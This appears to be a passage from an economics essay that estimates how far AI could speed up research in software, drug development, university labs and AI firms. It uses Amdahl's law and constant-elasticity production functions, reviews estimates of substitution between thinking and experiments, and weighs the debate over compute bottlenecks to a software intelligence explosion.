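The law dates from 1967 and concerns programs that can run only partly on many processors at once. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people who work with AI agents. If s is the share of the work that gets faster, and N is how many times faster it gets, then:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ N)

As N grows, s ÷ N shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1 ÷ (1 − s), which is 1.67 for the drug company. Making thinking ten times cheaper gives the company a speedup of 1.56, and making it a hundred times cheaper gives 1.66, which is nearly all of the possible gain.

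When applied to a budget, the formula assumes that every study needs as many mice, scans and technicians as before, no matter how much thinking goes into it. It also assumes that prices stay the same, and that a laboratory that can afford 1.7 times as many studies makes 1.7 times as much progress.

The assumption about mice and scans is the most doubtful. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions a well-known counterpoint from computing, Gustafson's law, which is based on the observation that people with more processors tend to take on more work instead of finishing the old work sooner. A laboratory with free analysis would presumably do more analysis too. It might study each mouse far more thoroughly and so need fewer mice.

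Economists also apply the formula to whole economies. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, report the growth economist Charles Jones's result that automating all cognitive labour without limit would raise national output by only 50 per cent. Cognitive labour accounts for about a third of output, so the formula gives 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3), or 1.5 times the original output.

### Letting thinking replace experiments

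A more general formula lets a laboratory use extra thinking in place of some of its experiments. Let c be the amount of cognitive labour and x the amount of physical inputs, both as multiples of today's amounts, so that each equals 1 now. The rate of progress R, also as a multiple of today's, is:

R = (s × c^θ + (1 − s) × x^θ)^(1/θ)

Economists call this a constant-elasticity production function, because the elasticity of substitution σ stays the same however much of each input the laboratory uses. The parameter θ (theta) expresses the same elasticity on another scale, with σ = 1/(1 − θ). A σ of 0.5 corresponds to θ = −1, and any σ below 1 to a negative θ.

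If the laboratory spends its money well, the weight on thinking has to equal thinking's share of cost. Suppose thinking takes 40 per cent of the budget. One per cent more thinking then costs 0.4 per cent of the budget. If the last dollar spent on thinking achieves as much as the last dollar spent on anything else, and a 1 per cent larger budget yields 1 per cent more progress, the extra thinking must raise progress by 0.4 per cent. At today's amounts, the formula gives that result only when the weight is 0.4.

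**Fixed inputs.** Suppose the laboratory gets unlimited thinking but can't get any more physical inputs, perhaps because every animal house and trial clinic is full. Then x stays at 1. When θ is negative, c^θ shrinks as c grows (with θ = −1 it is simply 1/c), so the thinking term disappears and leaves:

fixed-inputs ceiling = (1 − s)^(1/θ)

With s = 2/3 and θ = −1, twice as much thinking gives a speedup of 1.5, ten times as much gives 2.5, and a hundred times as much gives 2.94, close to the maximum of 3.

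**Fixed budget.** Now suppose thinking becomes free, and the laboratory can spend the money it saves on more physical inputs at today's prices. Physical inputs used to get a fraction 1 − s of the budget and now get all of it, so x rises to 1/(1 − s). Once thinking is unlimited, progress is proportional to x, and the ceiling is:

(1 − s)^(1/θ) × 1/(1 − s) = (1 − s)^((1 − θ)/θ)

With s = 2/3, the laboratory can buy three times as many physical inputs, so the ceiling on the speedup is 9, three times what it is when those inputs are fixed.

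The figures 3 and 9 come from the same accounts and the same θ. They differ only in whether someone can supply three times as many mice, microscopes and technicians at today's prices. A forecast that doesn't specify this leaves out a factor of 1/(1 − s).

Amdahl's formula, 1/(1 − s), matches the fixed-inputs ceiling when θ = −1. It also matches the fixed-budget ceiling when thinking can't replace physical inputs at all, as in the drug company example. Only the fixed-budget ceiling requires extra physical inputs.

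Benjamin Jones, whose model of research appeared earlier, gave an example with fixed inputs in *AI in Research & Development* (Jones 2026), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. He supposed that a team works at a productivity of 1 on every task and then becomes infinitely productive at half of them. If progress depends on the harmonic average of productivity across tasks (θ = −1), the result is 2. If the team could also move its staff and money from the finished half to the other half, the result would double again, to 4.

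At the extremes, θ matters more than the cost share. When thinking can't replace physical inputs (σ = 0), the fixed-inputs ceiling is 1, so even unlimited thinking doesn't speed research up. The fixed-budget ceiling is then 1/(1 − s), which is 3 when s is two thirds.

When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = c^s × x^(1 − s), and there is no ceiling. With s = 2/3, a thousand times as much thinking makes progress a hundred times faster, and a million times as much makes it ten thousand times faster. Agrawal and colleagues model science by multiplying the productivities of four stages: finding questions, having ideas, designing tests and testing. A weak stage lowers the product but doesn't cap it, so their model rules out a ceiling by assumption.

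When σ is just below 1, a ceiling exists but hardly matters. With θ = −0.1 (σ of about 0.9) and s = 2/3, the fixed-inputs ceiling is about 59,000, yet a thousand times as much thinking gives a speedup of only 57. A forecast would then depend much more on how much thinking AI can supply than on the ceiling. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats σ between researchers and computing as central to whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development.

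### Benjamin Jones's model

Jones derives the fixed-budget formula from his model of research tasks, in which "machines" include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. A team uses a machine for a task only if the machine gets more done per dollar than a person would. The team then divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make the fastest progress at current prices. The outcome depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive the machines are, and θ, which here measures how much poor performance at one task holds back the others.

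With θ = −1, the arithmetic is short. The cost of a unit of progress is the square of the average of the square roots of the tasks' costs. In Jones's earlier illustration, machines do half the tasks at a quarter of what people would cost:

- The square roots are 1 for a human task and 0.5 for a machine task. They average 0.75, so a unit of progress costs 0.75², or 0.5625.
- Spending on each task is proportional to its square root, which is why machines take only a third of the budget.
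- If the machines become infinitely productive, their tasks cost nothing. The average falls to 0.5 and the cost of a unit of progress to 0.25.

The same budget therefore buys 2.25 times as much progress (0.5625 ÷ 0.25). In this example, which is Jones's, machines are infinitely productive at every task they already do.

Small improvements in machines raise progress in proportion to their share of the budget, because the team can buy the same machine work for less and spend the savings on more research. Rearranging the work could add very little, because the team has already arranged it well. Large improvements reduce the machines' share of the budget as they proceed, so progress rises by less than simple scaling would give. In this example, doubling the machines' productivity raises progress by 23 per cent rather than 33 per cent.

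AI does only some of the work that machines do. If it does half of the machine tasks and becomes infinitely good at them, while telescopes and centrifuges stay as they are, Jones's maximum speedup falls from 2.25 to 1.44 times. AI can also take over tasks from people. In his examples, the maximum speedup is 4 times when machines take over 25 per cent of researchers' tasks and 225 times when they take over 90 per cent.

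Those two figures come from Jones's formula, which applies the same improvement to all machines. A speedup of 225 therefore requires telescopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators to become infinitely productive along with AI. Jones acknowledges that such multiples are harder to reach if they do not. The table uses his equations to calculate how much harder.

| Share of researchers' tasks taken over | Ceiling if all machines improve without limit | Ceiling if half of the existing machine tasks never improve |
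|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 |
| All | No ceiling | 36 |

Every figure in the table follows from the share of today's spending that pays for tasks which have not become free. After AI takes over 90 per cent of researchers' tasks, the tasks left to people account for a fifteenth of the original budget, so the largest possible speedup is 15², or 225. Unimproved instruments add another sixth of the budget, which lowers the maximum to 18, and their effect is greatest when AI has taken over nearly everything else.

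Automating tasks helps only if machines do them more cheaply than people. If machines with today's fourfold cost advantage took over every human task, progress would again speed up by a factor of 2.25. If they cost as much as people for the same work, there would be no speedup.

### Ceilings for three kinds of research

The next table applies both formulas to the low and high estimates of the cognitive share for software companies, drug companies and university laboratories. Jones usually assumes a θ of −1. He also considers a weaker bottleneck, with a θ of −0.5, which corresponds to a σ of two thirds.

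| Field | Cognitive share | Fixed inputs, θ = −1 | Fixed budget, θ = −1 | Fixed inputs, θ = −0.5 | Fixed budget, θ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software companies, low | 70% | 3.3 | 11 | 11 | 37 |
| Software companies, high | 85% | 6.7 | 44 | 44 | 296 |
| Drug companies, low | 25% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Drug companies, high | 55% | 2.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 11 |
| University laboratories, low | 25% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
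| University laboratories, high | 50% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

Two of the columns are identical because both formulas then square 1/(1 − s).

For drug companies and university laboratories, most of the ceilings are below 5. The highest, 11, assumes a high cognitive share, a weak bottleneck and an unlimited supply of physical inputs at today's prices. With a middle cognitive share of 40 per cent and θ = −1, a drug company's fixed-budget ceiling is 2.8, which it would reach if thinking were free. The speedup is 1.9 if thinking becomes ten times cheaper and 2.4 if it becomes a hundred times cheaper. If the company could replace its own staff for free but its suppliers carried on as before, the relevant share would be about 30 per cent and the ceiling about 2.

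The software figures are much higher and much less certain. The ceilings depend on the share of the budget left after cognitive work, 1 − s, and a small error makes a large difference when that share is small. Raising the cognitive share from 80 to 85 per cent lifts the fixed-budget ceiling for θ = −1 from 25 to 44. At a drug company, raising it from 40 to 45 per cent lifts the ceiling only from 2.8 to 3.3. A better estimate for software would have to start with the small part of the budget that pays for computing, test devices and people's hands-on work.

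Anthropic's cognitive share is somewhere between 20 and 60 per cent, so its fixed-budget ceiling with θ = −1 is between 1.6 and 6.3. An AI developer looks more like a drug company than a software company in this respect, because it spends so much on experiments.

### Why cost shares are not enough

A cost share describes how an organisation spends its money at today's prices, and on its own it determines only the effect of small changes. Suppose two laboratories each spend 40 per cent of their budgets on thinking. The first could replace many of its experiments with simulations, but the second could replace none. If thinking gets 1 per cent more productive, both speed up by about 0.4 per cent. If thinking becomes free and budgets stay fixed, the second speeds up by a factor of 1.7, while the first might reach 4.6 (with θ = −0.5) or have no ceiling.

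The cost share also changes as thinking gets cheaper. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones describe two opposing effects in the wider economy when σ is below 1. Automating more tasks raises the share of spending that goes to machines, but cheaper machine work lowers it. In the drug company's case, with θ = −1, a hundredfold fall in the price of thinking would cut thinking's share of the budget from 40 to about 6 per cent. The company would already have collected most of the gain from cheaper thinking, but someone who saw only the later accounts might conclude that thinking had never mattered much.

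σ may also change over time. Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat tasks as weak links, so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited. But people and machines can replace each other within a task. When firms can change which tasks they automate, the overall elasticity between machines and people no longer equals the elasticity between tasks. Something similar presumably happens in research. For example, a carmaker that learns to trust crash simulations moves part of its testing from the workshop to the computer, replacing physical inputs with thinking. This switch takes years, so ceilings that use a short-run σ are probably too low for forecasts several decades ahead.

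The fixed-budget case assumes that everyone can buy more physical inputs at today's prices. If thinking were free, a drug company could spend 67 per cent more on these inputs. But if its competitors did the same and prices rose by 25 per cent, it would get only a third more inputs, and the ceiling on its speedup would fall from 2.8 to 2.2. If suppliers couldn't produce any more, higher prices would absorb all of the savings, and the ceiling would be 1.7, the same as with fixed inputs.

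Benjamin Jones justifies treating prices as fixed on the grounds that R&D makes up only about 3 per cent of the economy. This is convincing for electricity, steel or office space, because other buyers use far more of them, but less so for electron microscopes, laboratory mice and patients with a rare disease, where researchers account for most or all of the demand. A single laboratory can treat the fixed-budget ceiling as roughly accurate, but a whole field that adopts AI at once should expect a limit between the two ceilings, at least until suppliers expand.

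AI could also raise the ceiling by making physical inputs cheaper. If the price of all physical inputs halved, a fixed budget would buy twice as many, and the drug company's ceiling would double from 2.8 to 5.6. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how this might happen, with people first moving into running experiments, perhaps directed by AI scientists, and robots taking over later. This is a plausible route to much larger speedups, but it requires robots and factories as well as AI that thinks. The estimate of 40 per cent already includes the design work and paperwork that go into the price of a purchase, so a forecaster who also lowered equipment prices because AI could do that work would count the saving twice.

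Better experiments raise a similar problem. The same paper argues that, if experiments are the bottleneck, it would be worth using the equivalent of millions of years of researchers' work to design the most useful ones and analyse their data. Laboratories today probably do choose many experiments with too little thought. But σ already measures how readily more thought can replace experiments. A forecaster can account for the benefit of more thought by raising σ or by assuming more productive experiments, but doing both would count it twice.

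Both formulas assume that doubling every input doubles progress. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), doubling research effort less than doubles progress if parallel teams duplicate one another's work. If each doubling of effort raised progress by only 50 per cent, a ninefold ceiling on the speedup would fall to about 3.6-fold. AI systems that share their results instantly might duplicate less work than human teams, but thousands of copies of one model might have the same ideas.

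### Amodei's case for a tenfold speedup

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicts much faster progress in biology than most of these ceilings allow. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. Each copy works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and can do anything a person could do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments.

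Amodei adapts his phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" from the way economists discuss labour and land. An air force short of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory short of data may gain little from more intelligence. For any task, Amodei wants to ask how much being smarter helps, and how soon. He lists five things that can limit the gain: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the unpredictability of complex systems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics.

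Few of these limits appear clearly in a budget, since waiting costs little. Where delays hold up research, the largest possible speedup is smaller than the one calculated from the cost share.

Amodei nevertheless expects AI to make at least ten times as many major discoveries in biology, and so to fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He estimates that more than half of all progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things. He thinks talent limits these discoveries more than experiments do, for three reasons. First, a small number of people make most of them, often repeatedly. Second, many could have come years earlier. For example, biologists knew of the CRISPR system in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Third, successful projects often began as cheap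 side projects. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

If he is right, an average budget is the wrong guide to basic biology. Most of the money in drug development goes on trials, while the discoveries that make new drugs possible may cost little and consist largely of thinking. Spending would then be a poor measure of what produces progress, contrary to the assumption that laboratories spend each dollar where it achieves most. This is a serious objection to using cost shares, but the evidence for it comes from successes. A scientist who makes several discoveries may also have the best-equipped laboratory, and an idea that looks obvious in hindsight may have been one of hundreds that looked equally promising at the time. Counting the cheap side projects that failed would be a better test.

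According to the formulas, a tenfold speedup on a fixed budget requires thinking to make up at least 68 per cent of the cost of research if θ = −1, and at least 54 per cent if θ = −0.5. The estimates for drug companies and university laboratories run from 25 to 55 per cent. Amodei's tenfold figure therefore fits only at the very top of that range and with the weaker bottleneck (θ = −0.5), unless the research that matters most involves far more thinking than average.

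Amodei doubts that biologists could make 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments and new instruments take a certain amount of time, and scientists have to repeat some of them in sequence to learn things they can't deduce. He is more open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, because many lines of research could run in parallel. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates more than 300 years of technological progress in a decade, an average speedup of about 30, but expects that researchers would eventually have to wait for experiments that can't run in parallel.

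Benjamin Jones agrees that Amodei asks the right question but expects a smaller speedup in fields that rely on experiments. He counts a tenfold speedup as "transformative". With θ = −1 and machines accounting for a third of the cost, AI has to take over about half of researchers' tasks before a tenfold speedup is possible, however intelligent it is. At 60 per cent of tasks, machines have to become about 100 times as productive, and at 80 per cent about 10 times. So once AI is very good, having it take over more tasks speeds up research more than making it more intelligent.

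These thresholds again assume that all machines improve. If half of today's machine tasks stayed as they are, AI would have to take over about 78 per cent of researchers' tasks to make a tenfold speedup possible.

Amodei and Jones disagree more about the numbers than about the logic. Amodei's AI is meant to do nearly everything a biologist does, not just analyse data. It would run experiments through laboratory robots or by telling people what to do. If robots did the work, AI could pass Jones's threshold. If people did it, their manual work would remain the bottleneck, and better instructions would help only as far as good design can replace repeated experiments. Jones summed up his view in his talk as "Bottlenecks kill infinities", and he expected experimentation to be the limit.

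Amodei also expects AI to find ways around these limits over time, for instance by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells. A commenter on an online forum thought *Machines of Loving Grace* still gave the limits too much weight, and asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or avoid most of them. The objection is fair for the distant future, but researchers would first have to check any replacement against animal tests, so the early years would still depend on them.

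Speedups well below tenfold could still matter a great deal. According to Jones, productivity has grown by about 1.8 per cent a year since the Industrial Revolution. A speedup of 1.44, the smallest in his examples, would raise that to 2.6 per cent. After 150 years at that rate, living standards would be about 50 times today's level, compared with about 15 times at the old rate.

But gains in one field may do little for the whole economy if slower fields hold it back. Jones calls this a double bottleneck. Suppose software research speeds up by a factor of 25 and drug research by a factor of 2.8, and the two matter equally. If the two fields combine as tasks do when θ = −1, the overall speedup is 5, far below the ordinary average of 14.

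### When ideas get harder to find

All these speedups apply at today's state of knowledge. Progress can slow as AI-assisted researchers use up the easier ideas. Suppose a field improves its results by 2 per cent a year, and a speedup of 3 raises that to 6 per cent. If the same effort yields half the percentage gain each time results double, the rate falls to 3 per cent after about 17 years. Jones cites evidence of this pattern in the whole economy and in computer chips, so he expects the first jump to be larger than the long-run gain.

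*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that automated research could boost output by far more than harder problems reduce it, but limits this argument to the cognitive side of research, because artificial researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data. Charles Jones and Tonetti's simulation includes improvements in AI's ability to produce ideas, but the gains still start slowly. Output per person is only 4 per cent higher after 20 years than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19 per cent higher after 40. These figures are preliminary and rely on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks firms have automated in the past.

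## Statistical estimates of how far thinking can replace experiments

A drug company that spends 40 per cent of its research budget on thinking has a fixed-budget ceiling of 2.8 if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, and 13 if σ is 0.8. Forecasts of what AI could do for research therefore depend heavily on σ, which economists have rarely tried to estimate. Most of the studies below compare researchers with equipment or computing, and one compares researchers with each other. None compares thinking with everything else that research needs.

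### How economists estimate σ

Economists can estimate σ from how firms respond to changes in prices. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the price of computing. If firms then use about 5 per cent more computing per researcher, σ is about 0.5. If they use about 20 per cent more, it is about 2. This method needs no measure of research output, but it assumes that firms choose the cheapest mix of inputs and that nothing else has changed how much computing they need.

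Economists can also compare teams, or years, with different mixes of inputs and look for the σ that best explains how much research each produced. The choice of output measure can reverse the result. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk use American patents in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder To Find?*. New patent applications per researcher rose by 1.1 per cent a year between 1968 and 2014. But if output means new applications relative to the patents already in force, output per researcher fell by 1.3 per cent a year.

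Research inputs also tend to rise together. A successful laboratory wins money for a postdoctoral researcher and a microscope at the same time, so its record doesn't show what either would have achieved alone. Whitfill and Wu, who study AI firms in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe a related problem with prices. If researchers get better at using computing, both their wages and their use of computing may rise. This would look as if firms were replacing researchers with computing, even if none had.

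Estimating σ is also difficult because small changes in inputs reveal little about it. The table shows the speedup from more thinking when physical inputs stay fixed and each kind of input starts with half the budget.

| Increase in thinking | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| Tenfold | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Hundredfold | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |

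If the amount of thinking doubles, the speedups predicted under different assumptions about how far thinking can replace experiments are too similar to distinguish with most measures of research output. The predictions differ greatly for a hundredfold increase, but no laboratory in the historical record has had a hundred times as much thinking per piece of equipment as a comparable laboratory.

### Strong and weak team members

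*Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2019) is the main statistical support for the θ of −1 that Benjamin Jones usually assumes. According to Jones, the study estimated a research production function like his own in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. θ appeared to be below zero in all of them and was about −1 in the median field, which corresponds to a σ of 0.5.

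If two researchers have abilities of 4 and 1, an ordinary average gives their team 2.5. With θ = −1, the team gets 1.6, much closer to the weaker member's ability.

However, the study measured differences between people, not between people and machines. Jones acknowledges this in a footnote and argues that the same analytic principles apply. The method can be applied to machines, but the estimate may not hold for them. A careless co-author can introduce errors that a brilliant one never notices, which has little to do with whether a brilliant analyst could do the same research with fewer mice.

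For fields without an estimate, Jones suggests asking whether failure at one critical step ruins the whole project. If so, θ can't be above zero. Many experiments would meet this condition, but θ could still be exactly zero, in which case research has no ceiling. The test therefore rules out very easy substitution without showing that there is a bottleneck.

### Adding equipment to the search for ideas

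Economists who argue that ideas are getting harder to find usually treat research output as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. The number of researchers has grown enormously while the economy's productivity growth has not, so each researcher seems to achieve less. Growiec and colleagues add a stock of R&D capital to this equation and estimate the new version for the United States from 1968 to 2019. They let the productivity of labour and of capital change separately over time, so that a general improvement in researchers' skills isn't mistaken for substitution between capital and labour.

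They give σ as 0.7 to 0.8 in their abstract and 0.6 to 0.8 in their introduction, so θ lies between −0.67 and −0.25. They conclude that a shortage of R&D capital has held research back, and that new ideas need more sophisticated laboratory equipment, not just more staff.

Their measures of both inputs are rough. They count everyone in certain occupations as R&D labour, including dentists, pharmacists, surveyors and computer support staff, few of whom do research. As a check, they also use a narrower group of scientists, engineers, and mathematical and computer workers.

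The capital figure may be a bigger problem. The study calculates it by adding up R&D investment from the national accounts and subtracting 15 per cent a year for depreciation. But the American national accounts count all R&D spending as investment, including researchers' pay. If the study uses that series, much of its "capital" is researchers' past work, and its σ measures how well new research can replace old research. That would make it a poor guide to how well thinking can replace equipment such as microscopes.

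### Computing and ability in computer vision

Besiroglu and colleagues measured output more directly, as an AI model's improvement in accuracy over the models researchers then used as the standard of comparison. They collected 151 models from 2012 to 2021 that either classified images or located objects in them, and used 136 in their combined analysis. To measure researchers' ability, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict a paper's citations and its journal's rank from its authors' records.

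In the combined analysis, 1 per cent more computing was associated with 0.15 to 0.18 per cent faster progress, and 1 per cent more ability with 0.28 to 0.30 per cent faster progress. Across all the paper's analyses, the results imply that a team that spends its money well would put 29 to 44 per cent of it into computing. The paper describes this as roughly five times as capital-intensive as American research in science and engineering.

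That comparison counts only equipment as capital and leaves out chemicals, animals and hands-on work. If computing takes 29 to 44 per cent of the computer-vision budget, people take the remaining 56 to 71 per cent. By the middle estimates, thinking accounts for only about 40 per cent of the budget at drug companies and 35 per cent at university laboratories. So computer-vision research in those years probably relied less on physical inputs than cell biology does, although it relied far more on machines.

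The study's estimates of σ cluster tightly around 1, which corresponds to a θ of about zero. (The study writes θ as ρ and uses the symbol θ for something else.) Taken at face value, this means computing sets no ceiling on progress, but the method may favour this result. It replaces the exact formula with an approximation that works well only when σ is close to 1. If σ is low and one input grows far more than the other, progress levels off in the exact formula but eventually falls in the approximation. Real progress doesn't fall when a team gets more computing, so the approximation may fit best with a σ near 1 even if the true value is lower.

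The measure of ability adds to the uncertainty. It has no natural unit, as Besiroglu and colleagues point out, so a score of 4 doesn't mean twice as much ability as a score of 2. A different scale could give a different σ. The computing figures also cover the published models and presumably leave out many of the failed experiments that came before them.

### Laboratories that lose or gain equipment

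A fire or a new national facility can change scientists' equipment for reasons unrelated to how good their ideas are. Studying such changes largely avoids the problem of inputs that rise together.

Baruffaldi and Gaessler, in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, studied scientists whose laboratories had fires, explosions or other disasters. Scientists who lost specialised equipment and materials, which they had built up over time for a particular purpose, had a large and lasting fall in output. Those who lost only generic equipment soon recovered.

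The scientists could presumably think as well as before, so the lasting losses suggest that thinking is a poor substitute for specialised equipment. But a purpose-built instrument or a collection of cell lines also takes its owner years of thought to develop. Part of what burned was therefore the product of cognitive labour, which an AI system might help to recreate more quickly. The rapid recovery from generic losses is also weak evidence for a high σ, because insurers may simply have paid for replacements such as new centrifuges.

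The opening of the Diamond Light Source, by contrast, gave local scientists access to more equipment. Diamond is a synchrotron in Oxfordshire, a ring-shaped accelerator that produces intense X-rays for studying proteins and materials. Besiroglu and colleagues report Helmers and Overman's (2017) finding that scientists near Diamond went on to publish more relative to those elsewhere in the UK.

This shows that equipment matters, but it doesn't show what σ is, because more equipment should raise output whether σ is 0.5 or 2. Estimating σ would also require knowing whether the gain was larger where there were more scientists to use the new beams. Some of the local gain may also have been work that would otherwise have been done elsewhere, if scientists moved closer to the beams or brought projects to them.

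### Staff and computing at AI firms

Whitfill and Wu applied the price method to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They used 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, to estimate how research computing per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing.

Their first estimate of σ is 2.58, or a θ of 0.61. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and firms bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. On this evidence, researchers and computing can easily substitute for each other.

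Whitfill and Wu's alternative estimate counts experiments instead of computing. As a developer's largest models grow, its researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. They measured how many experiments of nearly that size, or "frontier experiments", each firm could afford. The size of these experiments grew so quickly that their price rose faster than wages, even though computing got cheaper. Firms kept paying for them, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

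The two results come from the same firms and years. Accounting for the size of the largest training runs lowered σ from 2.58 to about zero. This counts against the first result, because the estimate shouldn't have changed if the amount of computing were the right measure. The second result depends more heavily on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most firms' research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments a firm could run never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs under study. They warn that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

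The assumed ratio came from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 per cent of R&D computing and final training runs took 10 per cent. The definitions may differ. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimate of σ, but a change in the ratio over the decade would.

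Whitfill and Wu had better wage data for DeepMind, and the two estimates are 2.30 and about zero for that firm alone. They are 1.49 and −0.77 with data from 2020 onwards. Using local wages to isolate changes in pay that the firms didn't cause gives 2.77 and 0.13.

The conclusion that staff and computing are easy substitutes depends on how the price of computing is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They call the results qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 would mean that computing does set a ceiling, although a very high one at 0.89. The margin of error includes 1.

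### The dispute over computing bottlenecks

If AI systems took over AI research, they might improve their own algorithms faster and faster on existing computers. Some writers call this a software intelligence explosion. A low σ would probably stop it early, because the systems would have more ideas than they could test.

In their essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett expect such a bottleneck. They acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, so they borrow one from American manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval estimated a σ of 0.7 between labour and capital (θ = −0.43). If thinking and computing have equal weights, this limits the speedup from unlimited thinking to about fivefold. They also observe that experimental computing and software efficiency have both been growing three- to fourfold a year in AI, faster than in other areas of software. They take this as a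 sign that experiments matter, though not as a measure of σ, and they say the evidence is too poor to rule out a σ of 1 or more.

Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, doubts that estimates from factories are much use here. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while automated research could increase the amount of thinking thousands of times over. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

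The first point is a reason to distrust the figure of 0.7, but the true value could be lower as well as higher. The second is a better reason to expect a higher speedup. But smarter researchers who need just as many experiments would still reach the same ceiling, only sooner. They would raise the ceiling only if they learned more from each experiment or needed fewer of them.

Davidson thinks they can, because they could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop the unpromising ones early. A washing-machine factory doesn't have those options. He also argues that σ rises over time because organisations learn to use whatever they have plenty of. A factory that suddenly has twice as many workers is crowded at first and then reorganises. Fast AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, since a laboratory would also have to test a new way of doing research,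 and those tests might need computing.

Even with a fixed supply of computers, a developer can run more experiments of a given size as algorithms become more efficient. A sceptic could reply that only experiments near the frontier count, and that their size grows as fast as the algorithms improve. Davidson answers that developers' largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing. Frontier experiments have therefore been getting scarcer for a decade, yet progress in algorithms hasn't slowed.

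This is good evidence against a σ close to zero, which is Whitfill and Wu's frontier estimate. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.5 or 0.7, because the number of researchers also grew and may have made up for some of the shortage. A study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that progress in algorithms amounted to a factor of 2.5 a year in the largest models but only 1.5 in small ones. If that is right, small experiments may miss some of the best ideas.

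Davidson himself puts θ between −0.2 and 0 (σ between 0.83 and 1), mainly by judging which ceilings on the speedup are believable. With equal weights, a θ of −1 gives a ceiling of 2 and a θ of −0.2 gives a ceiling of 32. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited thinking, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. But this method estimates θ from a guess about the speedup, which θ is supposed to predict.

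The result also depends on the equal weights. A commenter on Davidson's post imagined a world with today's computers and only one, slow researcher. The same formula would imply that adding any number of superintelligent colleagues could make AI progress there at most about four times as fast. That is absurd, because today's industry already progresses far more than four times as fast as that researcher would alone.

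The result is absurd because it gives Bob's work a weight of one half. Researchers in his world would be so scarce that their work should get nearly all the weight. For a real developer, the share of the budget spent on thinking is a better guide to the weight, and Anthropic's share is somewhere between 20 and 60 per cent. The table shows the most that research could speed up if computing stays fixed.

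| σ | θ | Thinking has half the weight | 20 per cent | 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 5 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 | 3.1 | 98 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 | 9.3 | 9,500 |

Davidson's ceiling of 32 could therefore be as low as 3 or as high as 98 with the same θ. Uncertainty about how much AI developers spend on thinking makes forecasts less reliable, nearly as much as uncertainty about σ does.

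The commenter's more serious objection was that a low σ is hard to square with how AI developers spend their money. Computing for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and the labour of frontier researchers by three or four. If σ were well below 1, computing should by now be plentiful relative to researchers, its share of budgets should be shrinking, and extra researchers should be extremely valuable. Yet AI developers still spend most of their R&D money on computing. A low σ is consistent with this only if useful experiments have grown in size nearly as fast as the supply of computing.

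Davidson defines an explosion as software improving enough within a year to match the effect of at least 100,000 times more training compute. He puts the chance of one happening despite limited computing at 10 to 40 per cent, and concludes that a shortage of computing probably wouldn't matter much in the early stages. By his formula, however, a thousandfold increase in thinking makes progress 32 times faster if θ is 0 and only 10 times faster if it is −0.2, so the difference would appear fairly early.

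### What the 2026 models add

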